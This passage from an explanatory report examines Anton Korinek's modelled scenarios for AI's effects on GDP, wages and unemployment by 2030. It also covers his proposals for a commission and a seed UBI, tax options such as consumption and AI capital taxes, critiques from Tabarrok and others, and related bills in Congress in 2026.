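| GDP, relative to the no-AI path | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations, relative to the no-AI path | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations, relative to the no-AI path | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
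| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is growing at 15.4 percent a year by 2030, and 17.9 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Cognitive workers' wages end up slightly below their mid-2026 level. Electricians and construction workers do very well, because demand for their work rises in a richer economy and AI can't do that work. Korinek told the senators that AI would raise the value of trade skills, and in this scenario the effect is very large.

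The public expects something much milder. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about AI's abilities and use, then ran the answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario. About 10 percent of respondents were in line with the extreme scenario, according to *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's companion to the paper for general readers.

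### How the economy grows by a third and workers gain nothing

Suppose that total income on the no-AI path is 100. Workers receive 60 and owners of capital receive 40. In the extreme scenario, total income rises to about 132, but the labor share drops to 45 percent, and

0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60

so workers as a group still receive about 60. Owners of capital receive the other 72 or so, a gain of about 81 percent. Among workers, a large transfer takes place. Cognitive workers' total pay falls by 31 percent because fewer of them have jobs and those jobs pay less, and workers in other occupations gain nearly the same amount.

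The average wage rises by 9.7 percent in this scenario, but that average covers only people who have jobs. Unemployment is 11.9 percent instead of 3.8 percent, so about 8 percent fewer people are working, and total wages barely change.

Even that increase in the average wage depends on how fast the economy can add capital. Automation makes firms want more computers and data centers. If suppliers can build them quickly, the rental price of capital stays low and most of the productivity gain goes to wages. If they can't, firms bid against one another for scarce machines, and the machines' owners collect the gain. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital. When they lower that response to 1 percent in the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 34 percent above the no-AI path instead of 56 percent, and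 GDP 21 percent above it instead of 32 percent. The labor share falls to 41 percent, so workers receive about 50 percent of what GDP would have been without AI (0.41 × 1.21 ≈ 0.50). The average wage is then 9.2 percent below the no-AI path instead of 9.7 percent above it.

So the model doesn't settle whether AI raises or lowers the average wage by 2030. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their figure of 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because investors worldwide finance computing capacity, and builders can add that capacity in a year or two. As in the 2024 model, the effect on wages depends on whether capital grows fast enough to keep up with automation, and the paper supports its answer with reasoning rather than measurements.

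How quickly employers cut pay matters almost as much for cognitive workers. The main results assume that half the gap between actual pay and the pay that would keep everyone employed closes each year. If pay adjusted at once, cognitive wages in the extreme scenario would be 42 percent below the no-AI path, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If pay were very rigid, their wages would be 2.8 percent above the no-AI path and their unemployment rate would reach 24 percent. Korinek's 2023 argument was about falling pay, but with rigid wages the same fall in demand would first reduce employment. That fits the Stanford finding of fewer jobs at unchanged pay better than it fits Apollo's.

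### Even the extreme case stops short of AGI

In the extreme scenario, AI performs about half of cognitive work by 2030, whereas the 2023 aggressive scenario had machines doing all of it by November 2028. Korinek and colleagues also leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. This omission matters a lot for wages because manual workers are the ones who do well in their results. Capable robots would compete with manual workers such as electricians and leave displaced office workers with fewer jobs to move into.

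The new scenarios also come without probabilities. In 2023 Korinek gave each of his futures a probability of at least 10 percent. Now he and his coauthors say only that nobody can rule out any of the three, which makes the scenarios hard to prove wrong but gives a government less information to plan with.

Even in the model's extreme scenario, AI's contribution to research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because physical tasks hold research back and new ideas take time to accumulate. Research in the model never makes AI better at automating work, so any such effect has to enter through the assumed inputs. Yet METR reported this effect at Anthropic in November. According to Anthropic, more than one outside economist who read a draft thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Others questioned whether exposed occupations would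 shrink at all, or regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment.

The division into two groups is also crude. On its companion page, Anthropic gives nursing as a job that displaced programmers might move into, and says that AI can't bathe a patient. But the paper's cognitive group includes health care practitioners, among them registered nurses.

Korinek and colleagues say the muted labor data could mean either that AI's economic effects are small and will stay small, or that the United States is at the very beginning of large ones. Their model can't show which is right, because all three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. The capability forecasts favor the second reading, and the gap for young workers is compatible with it, but low unemployment in 2026 is weak evidence for either. Korinek told Axios that the next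 year or two will show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity are rising. A recession or another economic shock could hide the early signs.

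## What did he ask the government to prepare, and what came of it?

Korinek asked for a commission to study how different AI scenarios would affect workers, and an official plan, within 12 months, to reform the safety net and tax code in case AGI arrives. He also argued for a seed UBI, a tiny payment to everyone that could grow into a full income. As of December 2026, the government doesn't appear to have acted on either recommendation. Members of Congress have introduced several bills to help workers displaced by AI, but there is no evidence that his statement influenced them.

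### A policy for every scenario

Korinek wants policies that work whichever scenario comes true. In his article for the IMF's magazine, he calls this stress-testing, the term bank regulators use for checking whether a bank would survive a crisis.

For the historical scenario, he would keep much of today's workforce policy. Education, including in how to use AI, would make workers more productive, and regulation would deal with new harms such as excessive surveillance and dehumanizing working conditions. He thinks the rising value of trade skills could be a "healthy rebalancing" after decades in which cognitive workers benefited more from growth.

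These policies would not be enough in the AGI scenarios, where people would need an income that doesn't depend on work. Korinek suggests elements of UBI, UBC or some other way to give all Americans a share of what AI produces. Korinek (2024) argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that AGI would make many marketable skills obsolete and could dramatically reduce demand for higher education, though schooling would still matter for citizenship. Students who start a four-year degree for the sake of a career are therefore relying on AGI not arriving soon.

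A large UBI might be essential after AGI, but Korinek opposes it now, and would oppose it in the historical scenario, because existing programs target help better and cost less. A universal payment also goes to millions of people who don't need it.

### The seed UBI

He proposes starting with a payment too small to matter much as income, to make the government build a system that can pay everyone, which he says takes a long time. The payment would increase automatically if one of the AGI scenarios occurred. Meanwhile, the government could use the same system to send people money after a natural disaster or during an economic crisis.

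Korinek names no amount, so these figures are our own. At $10 a month for 260 million adults, slightly fewer than the United States now has, a seed UBI would cost about $31 billion a year, or 0.1 percent of a GDP of a little over $30 trillion. At $1,000 a month, it would cost $3.1 trillion, or about 10 percent of GDP. Even the seed UBI is expensive for what is mostly a test of the payment system. Paying $10 once a year would test the same system for $2.6 billion.

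The harder problem is deciding when to raise the UBI from $10 to $1,000. Korinek wants benefits to scale with economic developments, productivity growth and the pace of automation, but he gives no formula, and the obvious indicators may not reflect what happens to the people he is worried about. In the extreme scenario for 2030 that Korinek and colleagues modeled, cognitive workers' wages fall most if employers cut pay immediately. But overall unemployment is then only 3.1 percent, lower than without AI, so a UBI that grew with unemployment would not increase.

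Total wages are no better as a trigger, because manual workers' gains in the extreme scenario hide office workers' losses. The labor share drops steeply, but it also drops in the substantial scenario, where workers as a group earn slightly more than they would without AI.

A negative income tax would avoid much of this problem. The government would pay people whose income is below a set level, and pay them more the further below it they are. If an accountant's pay collapsed, her payment would rise even if the national statistics looked fine. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, makes a negative income tax the central policy in a phased "least regret" strategy. The paper uses an automated, multi-agent evaluation to assess 24 policies against disruptions ranging from mild shocks to an economy without human labor. This method can compare arguments for the policies but can't show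 how they would work in an economy nobody has seen.

In a DeepMind Institute essay with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies on Korinek's test, durability across scenarios, and on three other criteria: welfare and resilience, agency and democratic empowerment, and feasibility. Agency is a useful addition because a generous UBI could keep people out of poverty in every scenario and still leave them dependent on whoever controls the payments.

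### Where the money would come from

The United States relies heavily on taxing labor, so revenue could shrink just as the need for a UBI grew. In 2023, Korinek left this problem to the proposed commission. In his 2024 paper, he suggested taxing capital, including AI-related assets, or introducing new value-added taxes. He also pointed out that no well-established institutions exist for large-scale redistribution between countries, so workers in poor countries might get no compensation.

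Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the taxes in more detail. While labor is losing its value but people still consume most of what the economy produces, they would rely mainly on a tax on consumption. A constant consumption tax at rate *t* has the same effect as a tax of

t / (1 + t)

on wages, combined with a one-time levy at the same rate on the wealth people already have. A 25 percent consumption tax, for example, is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on wages and a 20 percent levy on existing wealth. If wages disappear, the levy on wealth still raises money, and it does so without discouraging new investment. The tax would also fall on the UBI when people spent it. At a rate of 25 percent, $1,000 would buy $800 worth of goods.

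Korinek and Lockwood then consider an economy further in the future, in which autonomous AI systems absorb a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. A consumption tax would miss those resources, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI systems' capital directly. They compare the tax to a harvest, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at around 4 percent. They warn against taxing robots and computing hardware much earlier, since this would discourage investment.

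They also make a better case for UBC than Korinek did in the Senate statement, where he only mentioned it. Shares in AI companies pay modest returns if AI stalls and large ones if it transforms the economy, so nobody has to decide which scenario has arrived. But the stakes must be large or grow enormously. At a 5 percent return, an income of $1,000 a month requires a stake of $240,000 per adult. In his slides for a June 2026 keynote, which the Bank of England published, Korinek still listed both UBC and UBI and asked whether work should be mandatory at all.

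### How much would workers need?

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in the extreme scenario, the government would have to transfer about 9 percent of GDP to cognitive workers to keep their total income at its no-AI level. That is about as much as the country spends on Social Security and Medicare together. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20 percent better off. But they note that transfers of this size in response to technological change are unprecedented, and that after past shocks, such as competition from Chinese imports, compensation mostly didn't happen on its own.

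Compensating workers can be harder when AI is less capable. Korinek and colleagues consider a case in which AI is only as capable and as widely used as in their substantial scenario, but firms mostly use it to replace people. No new tasks appear, displaced workers struggle to find other jobs, and the supply of capital responds weakly. GDP ends up 7.2 percent higher than without AI, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of that gain. The transfer, nearly 6 percent of GDP, is smaller than in the extreme scenario but leaves little of the gain for anyone else. A UBI that scaled with productivity would work poorly in this case, because GDP grows less than in the substantial scenario while workers need more help.

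The economist Alex Tabarrok is more optimistic. In a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), he argues that a falling labor share need not mean falling labor income, and works out how far the share can drop before workers as a group lose. Suppose that without AI the economy grows at 2 percent a year and workers receive 60 percent of income. If AI raises growth to a rate *g*, workers are no worse off after ten years as long as the labor share is at least

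60% × [1.02 / (1 + g)]¹⁰

This is about 45 percent if growth is 5 percent a year and 28 percent if growth is 10 percent. Tabarrok applies the calculation to three views of AI's future.

| View | Annual growth | Labor share after ten years | Transfer needed, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic pessimist | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% |
| Economic optimist | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| Technological optimist | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% |

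The calculation applies even to Korinek's AGI scenarios. After ten years of the 18 percent growth in his 2024 model with Suh, a transfer of only about 14 percent of GDP would give workers the income they would have had without AI, even if they earned nothing. Korinek and Tabarrok largely agree that the country could afford to compensate workers, but Korinek worries that most people would have no claim on the money.

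Tabarrok's calculation treats workers as one group, as he acknowledges, while the 9 percent estimate concerns the cognitive workers who lose. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) thinks that estimate overstates the problem. A retiring accountant doesn't have to become a nurse, because a young person can choose nursing instead of accounting. He admits this won't achieve much by 2030. He would also shift taxes from labor to consumption, which at a labor share of 45 percent would save workers 55 cents for every dollar shifted. That helps people who still earn wages, and he agrees that the unemployed would need payments as well.

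Korinek offers two precedents for paying large sums quickly. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid its slaveowners roughly 5 percent of GDP after abolition. The British payment was a single settlement for a wealthy group, so it is weak evidence of what a government would do for displaced clerks. The American example is better, but it also challenges Korinek's claim that a new payment system must come first, because existing programs delivered the benefits. However, those programs supported people through a temporary crisis, and after AGI people might need support for life.

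### Steering AI instead

Daron Acemoglu wanted the government to influence the kinds of AI that companies build. Acemoglu (2023) told the forum that generative AI is uniquely able to produce tools that complement workers, and that such tools could raise productivity and wages. He thought the industry was heading toward automation and surveillance, which would increase inequality, limit wage growth and probably raise productivity less than hoped. That outcome resembles the case in which compensation uses up 84 percent of the gain, and preventing it would be much better than trying to repair the damage afterward.

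Korinek also told the senators that the country needed to steer technological progress, but his recommendations included no measure for doing so. His later work explains how steering could work. A tax on robots, for instance, would encourage firms to spend less on improving robots and more on technology that raises workers' productivity. Korinek and Lockwood report that such steering can be worthwhile when redistribution is costly, but becomes ineffective once labor has lost most of its value. It therefore suits the historical scenario and perhaps the period leading up to AGI.

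### The two recommendations

The commission that Korinek proposed would bring together AI experts, who would lay out scenarios including AGI, and economists, who would work out the consequences. It would have four tasks:

1. Evaluate how each scenario would affect the workforce and the distribution of income.
2. Evaluate how well the existing safety net would protect workers in each scenario.
3. Examine how to reform the safety net and the tax code, including unemployment insurance, the earned income tax credit, Social Security, Medicare, Medicaid, food assistance (SNAP) and cash assistance for poor families (TANF).
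4. Analyze how to raise enough tax revenue if the role of labor declines.

He also asked the Senate to instruct the Department of the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services to write an operational plan within 12 months. The plan would set out the laws and regulations needed to carry out reforms in an AGI scenario, and it would have four elements:

1. Criteria for who is eligible.
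2. Ways to distribute the money through existing infrastructure such as Social Security.
3. Sources of funding.
4. Mechanisms that adjust benefits to economic developments, productivity growth and the pace of automation.

Both requests are modest. Neither would give anyone money, and the recommendations don't include the seed UBI that Korinek advocates earlier in the statement. The timing is awkward because he gives the departments a year but sets no deadline for the commission, so officials might have to plan the reforms before the commission has decided which ones are needed.

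### What Congress did

Schumer mentioned neither recommendation when he closed the forum. In May 2024, the four hosts published their conclusions in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a roadmap for the Senate's committees. In the workforce section, they encouraged laws on training, consultation with workers and unions, and changes to high-skilled immigration. Their proposal closest to Korinek's concerns was to explore the long-term future of work as general-purpose AI becomes able to displace people, and to develop "an appropriate policy framework in response".

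That sentence could cover almost any policy, including a UBI, but the senators assigned the work to nobody and set no deadline. They also backed S. 2138, a bill that would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure how automation affects jobs and have a board advise the Department of Labor on workforce development. Better statistics would help a commission like Korinek's, but the board would have no mandate to redesign the tax code or the safety net. The working group also sought at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defense, about the cost of a $10-a-month seed UBI.

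Better data was still on the agenda in July 2026, when a Republican and a Democratic senator were pushing for more information on AI's effects on workers, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). By then other members of Congress had begun to write bills for a job market badly damaged by AI.

In August, Representative Greg Casar and two other House Democrats introduced a bill to tax AI tokens, the units companies use to measure what their models read and write (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the revenue would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The bill is an alternative to Korinek's approach because the government would pay for work instead of replacing wages. Korinek and Lockwood support token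 taxes while people still consume most of what is produced, but only on consumers' own use, because taxing business use would distort production.

In September, Senator Mark Kelly proposed that the companies benefiting most from AI pay into a federal trust fund for workers (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). Supporters quoted in Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) mention job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. A dedicated fund addresses part of Korinek's question about revenue, but training would do little for workers if there were no jobs left to train for.

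In October, Senator Ron Wyden introduced the bill closest to Korinek's idea of automatic scaling, with Schumer among the co-sponsors. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5 percent, compared with up to 26 weeks now. The bill would also cover more kinds of workers. In the 2026 model's extreme scenario, unemployment would pass that threshold, but in the version where employers cut pay at once, it would stay far below it. The 52 weeks of benefits would help people between jobs but wouldn't solve the problem for those whose occupations had permanently disappeared.

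Anthropic, where Korinek now works, also puts unemployment insurance first. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes expanding that insurance and adding support for particular industries. The company suggests that basic income, sovereign wealth funds or sharing equity might be necessary if AI causes unprecedented unemployment, but says it is less certain about the right answers there.

The closest thing to the commission Korinek proposed is a private one, the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce. Its chairs are former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Republican House speaker Paul Ryan, and two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, host it. Its members come from business, labor, academia and government, and they plan to spend a year writing policy playbooks for "multiple possible AI futures". They can study most of what Korinek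 wanted studied, but they can't order the Treasury to write a plan.
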